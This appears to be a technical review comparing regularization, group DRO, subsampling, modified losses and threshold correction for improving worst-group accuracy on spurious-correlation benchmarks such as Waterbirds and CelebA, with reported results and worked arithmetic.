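*Elastic Representation* applies two penalties to the network's last-layer features instead of its parameters. The nuclear norm of the feature matrix, which is the sum of its singular values, pushes the features towards a few independent directions. The squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries, shrinks every entry and makes the network less likely to drop one of two correlated features. The experiments used ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

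| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, from earlier studies | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| ERM, weight decay on the last layer | 78.9 | 44.8 | not tested |
| ERM, Frobenius norm only | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| ERM, nuclear norm only | 78.8 | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| ERM, both norms | 79.8 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| Group DRO, from earlier studies | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| Group DRO, both norms | 88.8 | 91.4 | 70.5 |

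All four penalties, including plain weight decay on the last layer, give worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 8 to 10 points above ERM's. But the ERM baseline comes from earlier studies, and the paper reports no unpenalized run of its own. The setups also seem to differ, since average accuracy is 97.1% in the earlier ERM result and between 89.0% and 89.7% for all four penalized models. Such a uniform drop is more likely to come from averaging over the balanced test set in the new runs than from every penalty lowering average accuracy by about 8 points. Some of the apparent gain in worst-group accuracy may also come from a difference in training rather than from the penalty.

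On CelebA, only the combination of both norms helps. In the paper's experiments there, accuracy rose for both blond groups and fell for both dark-haired groups as the penalty grew. The pattern reversed when the dark-haired groups were cut to about 1% of the images. The penalty therefore favoured whichever hair colour was rare, so some of the gain for blond men may come from a shift towards the rarer label rather than from less reliance on gender.

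Regularization improved accuracy far less than a robust objective did. Even with both norm penalties, ERM trailed unpenalized group DRO by 34 points on CelebA and 9 points on CivilComments. Adding the norm penalties to group DRO raised its accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the effect of a penalty alone. A linear model trained on three domains fitted its noisy training data almost perfectly, but its mean squared error was 29.3 on new data from those domains and 63.9 on an unseen domain. An ℓ2 penalty reduced these errors to 3.6 and 13.6. Although both errors fell greatly, the error on the unseen domain went from about twice the error on the training domains to almost four times.

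Weight decay had a more surprising effect in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), which studied methods that receive masks marking the irrelevant part of an image and penalize the model for responding to it. One of the datasets, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the patch always matches the digit in training but not in testing. Ordinary training without regularization had a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%, while the simplest mask-based method, which also uses weight decay, reached 85.4%.

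When Ghitu and colleagues withheld some of the masks, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay hardly changed. They suspected that weight decay was responsible for much of the accuracy credited to the masks, so they repeated the experiment with different weight decay coefficients. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of four methods fell quickly as the coefficient moved away from its tuned value, but did not vary with the share of masks provided. The shares tested appear to include zero, where such a method is just ERM with weight decay. One new method, which had the best accuracy at 94.7%, needed no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks.

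On a second dataset, which adds larger coloured patches to photographs of skin, withholding masks did lower accuracy slightly, but weight decay was still among the most important settings. Ghitu and colleagues present these results as heat maps without exact numbers and treat the role of weight decay as a hypothesis. They did not test it directly by running ERM with weight decay as a separate baseline.

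The type of spurious attribute may explain why a penalty helped here and hurt on Waterbirds. If a linear model spreads a fixed effect evenly over k equally bright pixels, the sum of its squared weights is proportional to 1/k. The penalty is therefore four times as large for a 25-pixel cue as for a 100-pixel cue, which discourages the model from using a small patch. The background of a bird photograph is large, and a pretrained network already has features that describe it, so the penalty may be smaller for using the background than for using the bird. Neither paper tested this explanation.

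### Where group DRO does not help

In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) compared ERM and group DRO on five datasets while studying whether attackers can tell which examples a model was trained on. They trained each model on half the usual training data, with a weight decay of 0.01 for images and 0.0001 for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

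| Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.2 | 34.3 | 93.7 | 78.1 |
| CelebA | 62.8 | 42.7 | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| MultiNLI | 91.4 | 61.8 | 85.3 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 90.4 | 53.3 | 81.8 | 68.6 |
| FMoW | 90.8 | 31.0 | no result | no result |

Group DRO raised test accuracy on the first four datasets, but not in the same way. On Waterbirds, the whole gain came from fitting the worst group better, since the gap between training and test accuracy was about 16 points for both group DRO and ERM. On the two text datasets, group DRO fitted the worst group less well than ERM in training but still did better in testing.

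FMoW is a dataset of satellite images to be classified into 62 types of land use, with the continent as the group. It is part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts. Zhang and colleagues found group DRO unstable on FMoW and left it out of their results because it failed to improve worst-group validation accuracy after what they describe as an extensive grid search.

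For ERM, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. They then appear to have kept the best ERM settings for group DRO and varied only C, a parameter that adds more to the loss of smaller groups to allow for their larger generalization gaps. The best ERM run lasted 20 epochs, the shortest length they tried.

Settings tuned for ERM can be wrong for group DRO, especially the stopping epoch. Sagawa and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, group DRO had its highest worst-group accuracy after one epoch, when ERM had its lowest. On MultiNLI, stopping early hardly affected ERM. The best stopping time therefore depends on both the dataset and the method, and the FMoW result does not rule out group DRO working there with stronger weight decay or a shorter run.

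Better tuning may also not be enough. ERM's average accuracy on FMoW fell from 91.6% in training to 50.9% in testing, so the problem is not limited to one group. The test images come from different years than the training images. The smallest group, Africa, has 1,582 training images, and half of those, spread over 62 classes, is about 13 per class. Retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on FMoW by 1.4 points, though it worked well on the other four datasets.

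Group DRO protects only against new mixtures of its training groups, and images from another year or from a new domain in DomainBed may not resemble any such mixture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on DomainBed's seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or exceeded the state of the art on all of them. This gives reason to doubt that robust training helps on unseen domains, but it is only weak evidence about Waterbirds or CelebA, where the test data contain the same groups in different proportions or weighted equally.

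Shen and colleagues' altered datasets show the same limit within a group. Group DRO reached 59.2% accuracy when the blond men in the test images wore glasses, compared with about 86% in earlier studies of ordinary CelebA. In their version of CivilComments, the toxic comments that mention Black people also mention white people in testing but not in training. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on this version was 34.8%, compared with 69.4% on the original data.

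## Does discarding majority examples remove the need for regularization?

Group weights need regularization or early stopping because they lose their effect once the model fits every example. Subsampling may avoid this problem, although it has the same balanced objective as reweighting. When a linear model separates its training data, positive weights don't change the max-margin boundary, but discarding examples can remove support vectors and so move it.

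### When discarding moves the boundary

In the earlier one-dimensional example, every majority example had the same value, so discarding all but one of them would change nothing. Real examples vary, and a large sample contains more extreme values than a small one. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to explain why subsampling can help.

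Suppose a feature averages −4 in a majority class of 10,000 examples and +4 in a minority class of 100, with standard normal noise in both. On average, the majority example closest to the other class lies 3.85 above its class mean, at −0.15, and the closest minority example lies 2.51 below its class mean, at 1.49. The max-margin boundary is the midpoint, 0.67, but a boundary at 0 would minimize the higher of the two classes' error rates. Discarding 9,900 majority examples moves the boundary back to 0 on average. The minority error rate is about 0.04% with the boundary at 0.67 and 0.003% with it at 0.

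Whether subsampling helps depends on the tails of the noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that it lowers the worst class's error for Gaussian noise. No such guarantee is possible for uniform noise, because ERM does at least as well with a probability of at least about 1/16. If the noise were uniform between −1 and 1, the largest of 10,000 values would be about 0.9998 and the largest of 100 about 0.98, so the imbalance would shift the boundary by only 0.01. Their abstract attributes the benefit to "heavy tails", but a Gaussian has light tails by their own definitions, and they did not analyse heavier ones.

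When the classes are balanced but the groups are not, the imbalance changes the direction of the boundary. A spurious attribute separates the majority and minority groups within a class. If the majority's extra spread exceeds that separation, the minority examples lie inside the majority cloud and none of them is a support vector. The classifier then uses the spurious attribute as if the minority did not exist, whatever weight its examples have. Subsampling shrinks the majority cloud until the minority examples can affect the boundary again.

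With the sample sizes above, the extra spread is about 1.3 standard deviations, so this proof covers only attributes that shift the features by less than that. If the shift is much larger than the extra spread, ERM itself converges to a classifier that ignores the attribute. The theory also assumes that the training data are separable and that all groups have the same shape, which is symmetric in every direction. With Gaussian noise, separability requires the classes to be further apart in larger datasets.

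Chaudhuri and colleagues think the theory applies best in low to moderate dimensions, so they tested it on the four leading principal components of a fine-tuned ResNet50's features, which hold about 99% of the variance. Subsampling the data raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier trained on these components from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The leading Waterbirds feature did not look uniform in any group, so they concluded that their mechanism might contribute to the success of subsampling.

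### The cost of memorizing the majority

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explained the difference another way, for models with far more parameters than training examples. Such a model can memorize an example by fitting the random noise in it, but each memorized example makes the parameters larger. The max-margin classifier is the separating solution with the smallest parameters, so training favours features that leave few examples to memorize.

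Suppose there are 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize about 300 examples. If the feature that truly determines the label points the wrong way for 16% of examples, a model that uses it has to memorize about 480, so using the spurious feature requires less memorization. Reweighting changes neither count, but subsampling to 300 examples of each kind reduces the second to about 96, so using the true feature then requires less.

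The two explanations assume different data. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the true feature alone can separate the classes, in which case a strong spurious attribute does little harm. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the true feature is too noisy to separate the classes without memorization, in which case a clearer spurious feature makes the problem worse. Neither analysis shows which assumption better fits a network fine-tuned on photographs.

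Discarding majority examples may also help before the model fits its data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) predicts that removing majority data slows a two-layer network's early learning of a spurious feature. This prediction comes from theoretical analysis, not a subsampling experiment.

### Growing the model

Sagawa and colleagues tested reweighting and subsampling on CelebA, using ten-layer residual networks with widths from 1 to 96. With reweighting, the smallest network had the best worst-group error, 25.6%, and the error rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit all of the training data. With subsampling, larger networks did better, and a large one reached a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, almost the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%, although it trained on only 3.4% of the data.

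The same opposite trends appeared on Waterbirds with logistic regression on fixed random features. With 10,000 features and ℓ2 penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100, the subsampled models reached reasonable worst-group error at most penalties, whereas the reweighted models did so only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data.

### A broad comparison of balancing methods

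These experiments used small or simplified models. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on the usual pretrained models, with ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for MultiNLI and CivilComments. They balanced either the groups or only the classes. Balancing only the classes doesn't require labels for the spurious attribute. Their version of reweighting changes how often training draws each example, not its weight in the loss.

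The hyperparameter search tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, each with five random seeds, for 7,000 runs in all. It covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, and several batch sizes. Training ran for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. Worst-group validation accuracy determined the choice of both settings and epoch.

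The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. The last column limits the choice to runs with weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 64.2 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
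| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

With full tuning, group subsampling scores 1.7 points lower than group DRO on average, entirely because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three methods that use group labels in training.

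ERM also did much better here than in earlier work, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA against 41.1% under the standard settings of the 2019 group DRO experiments. The best ERM run used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate ten times higher than the 2019 run that reached only 37.8% with the same weight decay. A strong penalty therefore does not always hurt the rare group under ERM, and part of the advantage of robust methods in earlier comparisons came from poorly tuned baselines. The search also favoured high worst-group accuracy regardless of average accuracy, which the results do not include.

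### Without regularization and over long training

The last column of the table is the most direct test of whether subsampling needs regularization. With weak regularization, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, group DRO lost 10.3 and group reweighting lost 12. This left subsampling about 7 points ahead of group DRO and about 11 ahead of reweighting. These runs still had the usual small weight decay, and Idrissi and colleagues tuned their learning rate and batch size, so the test does not show that subsampling works regardless of settings.

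Accuracy during training followed the same pattern. Worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell with class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO, but was more stable with group subsampling. The difference was especially clear on Waterbirds, where the best subsampling run stopped after about 175 epochs, compared with 3 for reweighting and 6 for group DRO. Subsampling epochs are much shorter, though, because only 224 images remain.

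The subsampled models still had a gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, but continued training did not widen it much. They also still depended on group labels for model selection. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average validation accuracy instead, group subsampling lost 10.4 points, less than any other method but far more than it lost without regularization.

They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is fast. Its median epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO. Subsampling saves less total training time when it needs more epochs.

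### Early-stopped reweighting as partial subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues noticed that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Balanced sampling draws examples with replacement, so a short run repeats minority examples many times but never uses some majority examples. They report that the best reweighted CelebA model stopped after 3 epochs and had trained on only 44% of the majority examples.

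The idea is right, but the number does not match three epochs. After k draws from a group of N examples, the expected number of different examples seen is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k). If a CelebA epoch has 162,770 draws, half go to the two dark-haired groups, which together contain 138,503 images. The formula gives 44% of those images after one epoch and 83% after three. The paper's appendix lists 6.2 epochs for the best reweighted CelebA run, which would have seen about 97%.

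The 44% figure does fit the early-stopped group DRO run on CelebA in the 2019 experiments. That run lasted one epoch and also sampled the groups equally. On Waterbirds, one epoch would include only about 29% of the landbirds on land. Leaving out majority examples could therefore explain some of the benefit of early stopping in those experiments.

Subsampling only partly resembles reweighting. It keeps 2% of CelebA's dark-haired images, far fewer than a single reweighted epoch reaches. It also shows each image of a blond man once per epoch, while reweighting shows it about 29 times. If training continues, reweighting eventually reaches the whole dataset and keeps repeating the rare images, while subsampled training never sees the discarded images.

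### The price in lost data

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so the smallest group determines how much data is lost. Delzer and Bender make this point about balanced data for last-layer retraining. If Waterbirds had only ten waterbirds on land, subsampling would leave 40 images.

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, argue that the discarded data would often have helped little. When one class is rare, even unlimited data from the common class cannot show where the rare class is more likely. They proved that in the worst case, every method's excess error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the number of minority examples, and that a simple classifier trained on subsampled data achieves this rate. At that rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many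 minority examples, however many majority examples there are.

They proved the same limit for groups whose inputs overlap little. But the limit applies to the hardest possible data, and a method can do better if it exploits structure that the groups share. In their survey of published results, subsampling was usually within 1 to 4 points of the best method. The exceptions were MultiNLI and a version of CIFAR-100 with classes of unequal size, where subsampling reached 53.1% and the best method reached 59.5%.

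On MultiNLI, group DRO beat group subsampling by 9 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation words, which appear in only about 7% of the pairs, are too rare to dominate the data. The model still has to learn other features, and discarding 96% of the pairs makes that harder. Group DRO keeps all the data and adjusts its weights gradually. Lost data cannot be the whole explanation, however, because group reweighting discards nothing and did almost as badly as subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues reply that reweighting has an effect similar to subsampling when training stops early, but by their formula the best reweighted run, which lasted two epochs, would still have used about two thirds of the examples in the largest groups.

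*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives another reason to keep some surplus majority examples. Their variety helps the model filter out irrelevant features, although this benefit shrinks quickly as the imbalance grows.

A small sample also makes the trained model depend more on which examples remain. Averaging many models, each trained on a different subsample, reduces this variance. *A replica analysis of under-bagging* (Takahashi, 2024) compares this approach with weighted training on all the data, for a linear classifier and two overlapping classes. With the best weights, the two performed almost equally well, which suggests that reweighting combined with regularization can perform about as well as repeated subsampling. The derivation is heuristic and concerns rare classes, not spurious attributes.

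Subsampling by class can also discard the rare groups it is meant to protect. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Matching the number of landbirds to the number of waterbirds removes about 70% of the landbirds, including most of the 184 on water. Class subsampling improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the rare blond men belong to the smaller class and so are all kept.

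LaBonte and colleagues trained their models without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, class reweighting improved worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain collapsed as training continued, whether they reweighted through the sampling or the loss. They attribute the collapse to overfitting the rare group within the smaller class.

They then combined the two methods, discarding only part of the larger class and sampling the rest so that the classes were balanced. With two landbirds kept for every waterbird, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for class reweighting alone. The combination was also the best class-balancing method on CivilComments, at 77.6%, but on CelebA it did not beat class subsampling, which reached 74.1%.

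## Can a different loss make a perfectly fitted model group-robust?

Subsampling changes the outcome of training by removing examples, but one can also keep every example and change the loss. Training with cross-entropy leads a linear model to the max-margin classifier however the examples are weighted, and the proofs of this result depend on how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows. With a different loss, the example weights might still affect the classifier after a perfect fit. Strong regularization would then not be the only way to make a robust objective work.

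### A loss that falls more slowly

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the tail of cross-entropy, meaning how the loss shrinks at large margins. With two labels and a margin m, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m). They replace this exponential tail with a power of the margin:

ℓ(m) = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

Below the switching point β, the loss can take any form that keeps the whole function convex, smooth and decreasing. In the experiments, β is 1, so with α = 1 the loss is a rescaled logistic loss for margins m up to 1 and 1/m for larger margins.

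Under cross-entropy, giving an example a weight of 62 amounts to lowering its margin by 4.1, which matters less as the margins grow. Under the new loss, an example with weight 62 and margin m has a loss of 62/m, the same as an unweighted example with margin m/62. The weight therefore has the effect of dividing the margin by 62, however large the margin is.

Wang and colleagues proved that, for a linear model on separable data, gradient descent with this loss converges to the direction that minimizes

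Σ_i w_i / m_i^α

among all parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every training example correctly. Here w_i is the weight of example i and m_i its margin. The limit depends on the weights, but not on the starting point, the value of β or the shape of the loss below β.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with 99 majority examples at +2 and one minority example at −1, the logistic loss always led to a boundary at 0.5. The table shows how the limits for the two losses differ in this example, with α = 1.

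| Weight of the minority example | Logistic loss | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 99 (equal group weights) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99² | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A boundary further from −1 leaves more room for new minority examples. Without weights, the polynomial-tailed loss leaves less room than the logistic loss, because all 99 majority examples keep pushing the boundary toward −1. Ordinary reweighting mostly corrects this, but the minority gets more room than under the max-margin boundary only when its weight is much larger than the imbalance ratio.

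Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for two classes whose examples form clusters in a high-dimensional space, with τ times as many examples in the majority class as in the minority. In such a space, different examples lie almost at right angles, so the model can set each margin almost separately, and the squared length of the parameters grows with the sum of the squared margins. Minimizing Σ w_i/m_i for a fixed length makes each margin m_i proportional to the cube root of the example's weight w_i. Each example contributes to the classifier in proportion to its margin, so the two classes contribute equally when the minority's margins are τ times as large as the majority's. This requires giving minority examples τ³ times the weight of majority examples.

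At an imbalance of 10 to 1, the ordinary weight of 10 multiplies each minority example's influence on the classifier by only 2.2, so the majority still has 4.6 times as much influence overall. Equal influence requires a weight of 1,000. Wang and colleagues proved that with a weight between half and twice τ³, the error on a balanced test set goes to zero as the data and dimensions grow, provided the clusters are far enough apart. On the same data, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth if the imbalance is severe enough. The theorems concern rare classes, not spurious attributes.

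Zhai and colleagues note that the result about the limiting direction also holds when the weights change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. This doesn't guarantee that group DRO will choose useful weights. In the one-dimensional example, all the examples in a group are identical, so for parameters of a given length, the group DRO objective is lowest when the smaller of the two margins is as large as possible. That puts the boundary at 0.5 under any decreasing loss. When the examples in a group vary, the loss's tail does matter, because a group's average loss under the polynomial tail depends on all of its examples, not mainly on those nearest the boundary.

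### What the CelebA figures measure

To test the loss on a network, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on 2% of CelebA. The four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images, and the smallest group was blond men. They trained without regularization past 100% training accuracy and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They also selected the checkpoint with the best weighted validation accuracy from each run as the early-stopped model.

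The table gives mean test accuracy in percent. The test set has 180 images from each group, so each figure is an unweighted average over the four groups, not a worst-group accuracy. Squaring exaggerates the ordinary weights, in line with the theory. Wang and colleagues used the largest exponent that kept training stable, which on CelebA was 2 instead of the theoretical value of 3.

| Weights | Cross-entropy, perfect fit | Polynomial tail, perfect fit | Cross-entropy, early stop | Polynomial tail, early stop |
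|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 78.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Squared | 78.7 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

The results for a perfect fit agree with the theory. Accuracy does not rise as the weights increase under cross-entropy. Under the polynomial-tailed loss, it starts slightly lower but gains about two points with each increase in the weights, and at squared weights it is 4 points higher than under cross-entropy.

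But early stopping helped more than changing the loss. Early-stopped cross-entropy reached 85.1%, compared with 82.7% for the fully fitted model with the new loss, and this 2.4-point gap is well over twice its standard error. Among the early-stopped models with squared weights, the new loss was 0.8 points ahead, which is within the variation between runs.

The ranking was different on a second dataset of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, with ten cats for every dog in training and equal numbers in testing. The fully fitted model with the polynomial tail and exaggerated weights reached 63.0% accuracy, about the same as early-stopped cross-entropy at 62.5%. Fully fitted cross-entropy reached 57% to 58% with either kind of weights. Here the new loss did make up for the lack of early stopping, although always answering "cat" would score 50%.

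Wang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on CelebA in a separate comparison, where they tuned each method and trained every model to a perfect fit.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6 | 43.1 |
| Vector-scaling loss | 82.6 | 51.3 |
| Polynomial tail, exaggerated weights | 82.4 | 53.3 |
| Group DRO, cross-entropy | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| Group DRO, vector-scaling loss | 83.2 | 58.2 |
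| Group DRO, polynomial tail | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| Group subsampling, cross-entropy | 82.3 | 72.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in mean accuracy from the polynomial tail came from the worst group, which gained 10 points, but the model still misclassified nearly half of that group's test images. The loss worked better with group DRO than alone, scoring 6 points higher than group DRO with cross-entropy.

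Two rows complicate the usual account. Group DRO with plain cross-entropy beat ordinary training by 17 points, even though every model fitted its training data. In the 2019 experiments on the full CelebA dataset, by contrast, group DRO gained nothing without strong regularization. The two sets of runs differed in data size, learning rate and length, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Subsampling, which keeps only 132 of the 3,255 images, had the highest worst-group accuracy, though with a standard error of 8.6 points.

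### Adding to the score or multiplying it

A different family of losses keeps the exponential tail and changes the score inside it. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined the earlier versions into a vector-scaling loss. For an example from group g with margin m, it is

ℓ(m) = ω_g log(1 + e^(ι_g − Δ_g m))

The weight ω_g multiplies the loss as in ordinary reweighting. The additive correction ι_g shifts the margin, and the multiplicative correction Δ_g rescales it. Setting ω and Δ to 1 and ι to 0 gives the logistic loss.

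At large margins, the loss is close to ω_g e^(ι_g) e^(−Δ_g m). The additive correction has then become another weight, e^(ι_g), and it fades for the same reason. The multiplicative correction stays in the exponent and grows in importance with the margin. Kini and colleagues minimized the loss over linear models of limited size and let the limit on the size grow. They proved that the direction converges to the solution of

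minimize ‖θ‖ subject to Δ_g m_i ≥ 1 for every example i in group g

Neither ω nor ι appears in it. An example with Δ = 1/2 needs a margin of 2, while an example with Δ = 1 needs only 1, so giving a group a smaller Δ moves the boundary away from that group.

In the one-dimensional example, let Δ be 1 for the majority and 1/2 for the minority. The constraints are 2w + b ≥ 1 and w − b ≥ 2, and the smallest solution is w = 1 and b = −1. The boundary moves from 0.5 to 1, which is twice as far from the minority example as from the majority example. Group DRO would not move the boundary back, because it would equalize the corrected margins, not the original ones.

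Multiplicative corrections reduce the influence of groups with small Δ early in training. When all scores are near zero, an example's gradient is proportional to ω_g Δ_g, so a small Δ acts as a small weight. On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set each group's Δ to its size relative to the largest group, raised to the power 0.3. This gives 0.29 for waterbirds on land. In the limit, that group's required margin is 3.5 times that of landbirds on land, the largest group, but at the start of training each of its images counts only 0.29 times as much. Multiplicative corrections are therefore combined with additive corrections or weights, which can offset the early loss of influence if chosen suitably.

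An experiment on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size shows the two phases. After 200 epochs, training accuracy was about 93% with multiplicative corrections alone. Including an additive correction raised it to about 97% and also raised accuracy on a balanced test set. After 300 epochs, balanced accuracy was almost the same with and without the additive correction, as expected if only the multiplicative part matters once the model has fitted its data.

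The drawback could last when a group is extremely rare. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) argues that the model then gets many rare examples wrong, so their margins are negative, and that multiplicative corrections may do harm. For an example with a margin of −3, the gradient with respect to the score is about 0.95 under the logistic loss but 0.20 with Δ = 0.29, so the correction to the model's worst mistakes on the rare group is about a fifth as strong. The paper concerns rare classes, but the arithmetic is the same for groups.

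### Proof for a model with a spurious attribute

Kini and colleagues' limit result doesn't establish how well the resulting classifier does on new data. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) studied this question for groups in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. In their data model, some of an example's features depend on the label and others depend on a spurious attribute, with Gaussian noise in every feature. The attribute agrees with the label in the majority group and disagrees in the minority.

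They trained a linear classifier with an exponential version of the vector-scaling loss, starting from zero weights and continuing indefinitely. When the loss's multiplicative factor Δ is roughly proportional to group size, with matching weights or additive corrections, they proved an upper bound on worst-group error that shrinks to zero as the number of features grows, provided the signal grows fast enough. The bound holds at any degree of imbalance, even when the spurious features are as strong as the true ones. With additive corrections alone, the worst-group error can stay above a fixed level however large the model becomes.

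In this setting, too, the examples are nearly orthogonal and all of them are support vectors. Each example's margin is then proportional to 1/Δ_g, so setting Δ_g in proportion to group size gives every group the same total influence. The weight of τ³ achieves the same balance under the polynomial tail.

The result extends to wrong labels. If a small constant share of the training labels is flipped, the classifier still fits every label, including the flipped ones, but its worst-group error approaches only that share. A classifier can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still have a low worst-group error, at least in this model.

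The assumptions are demanding. The number of features must exceed a multiple of the square of the number of examples, and the true features must be at least as strong as the spurious ones. Behnia and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a scaling that leaves the minority with fewer than one training example, although less extreme scalings avoid this problem. Their simulations, which use 200 examples from the same model, support the theory but solve the limiting problem directly instead of running the training.

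### How the corrections did on Waterbirds

Kini and colleagues tested the corrections on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet50, following the 2019 group DRO setup. They trained for 300 epochs without early stopping and reported results from the last epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 2.6 points.

| Correction | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
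|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Additive | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplicative | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 78.9 |

Multiplicative corrections added 7 points to ordinary training and almost 5 to group DRO, while additive corrections made little difference to either. Kini and colleagues did not tune the corrections, so tuning could raise these figures.

In the first row, group DRO gains 7 points on Waterbirds over ten runs, several times more than chance variation would produce. Group DRO therefore does help a fully fitted network on Waterbirds, although perhaps by less than the 17-point gain in 2019 suggested.

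No result in the table reaches the 84.6% that group DRO achieved with a strong penalty in 2019, or the 86.0% it achieved with early stopping. The best fully fitted model is about 5 points below the lower figure. These figures come from different papers, and Kini and colleagues' ordinary baseline is 8 points higher than the original baseline, so a fair test on the same code would probably not favour the fully fitted models any more than this comparison does.

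Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs fit the theory less well. With every method tuned and every model trained to a perfect fit, additive corrections reached 66.9% mean accuracy, versus 60.2% for multiplicative corrections alone and 60.5% for plain cross-entropy. Additive corrections helped even though the theory predicts that their effect fades, probably because 400 epochs are far too few to reach the limit. In the one-dimensional example, weights still mattered after a billion steps. Kini and colleagues also found that additive corrections beat multiplicative ones in most of their tests on unequal classes, and suggested that the multiplicative version was slower to fit the data.

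The corrections also take work to choose. When Wang and colleagues searched the ranges that Kini and colleagues had published, training with the combined loss gave only 58.6% on cats and dogs. A wider search gave 69.3%, the best result of any method they tried.

### Correcting the classifier after training

One can also leave the loss alone and adjust the trained model. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, argue that large models don't need a fundamentally different kind of training. They propose correcting a trained model by either retraining its final classification layer on the features it has learned or moving the threshold at which it chooses one label over the other. They report that with such a correction, making the model larger can improve both average and worst-group accuracy.

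Moving the threshold is the simplest of these methods. Once the model has fitted its training data, its scores on training images are usually far from the threshold, while its scores on difficult new images may be close to it. A small shift can then change predictions on new images without causing training errors. In the one-dimensional example, moving the ERM boundary from 0.08 to 0.5 has the same effect as training for an extremely long time.

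A single threshold can help only if the errors are mostly in one direction. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men, and "blond" is also the rarer label. The model tends to misclassify these men as dark-haired, so lowering the threshold for "blond" helps them but causes more errors on dark-haired people.

Waterbirds is harder, because the background misleads the model in both directions. Suppose a model adds 1 to its score for a waterbird and subtracts 1 for a landbird, then adds 1.5 for water and subtracts 1.5 for land. Waterbirds on land score −0.5 and landbirds on water score 0.5, so any threshold that classifies the first group correctly misclassifies the second. Fixing this requires refitting the final layer to reduce the background's influence.

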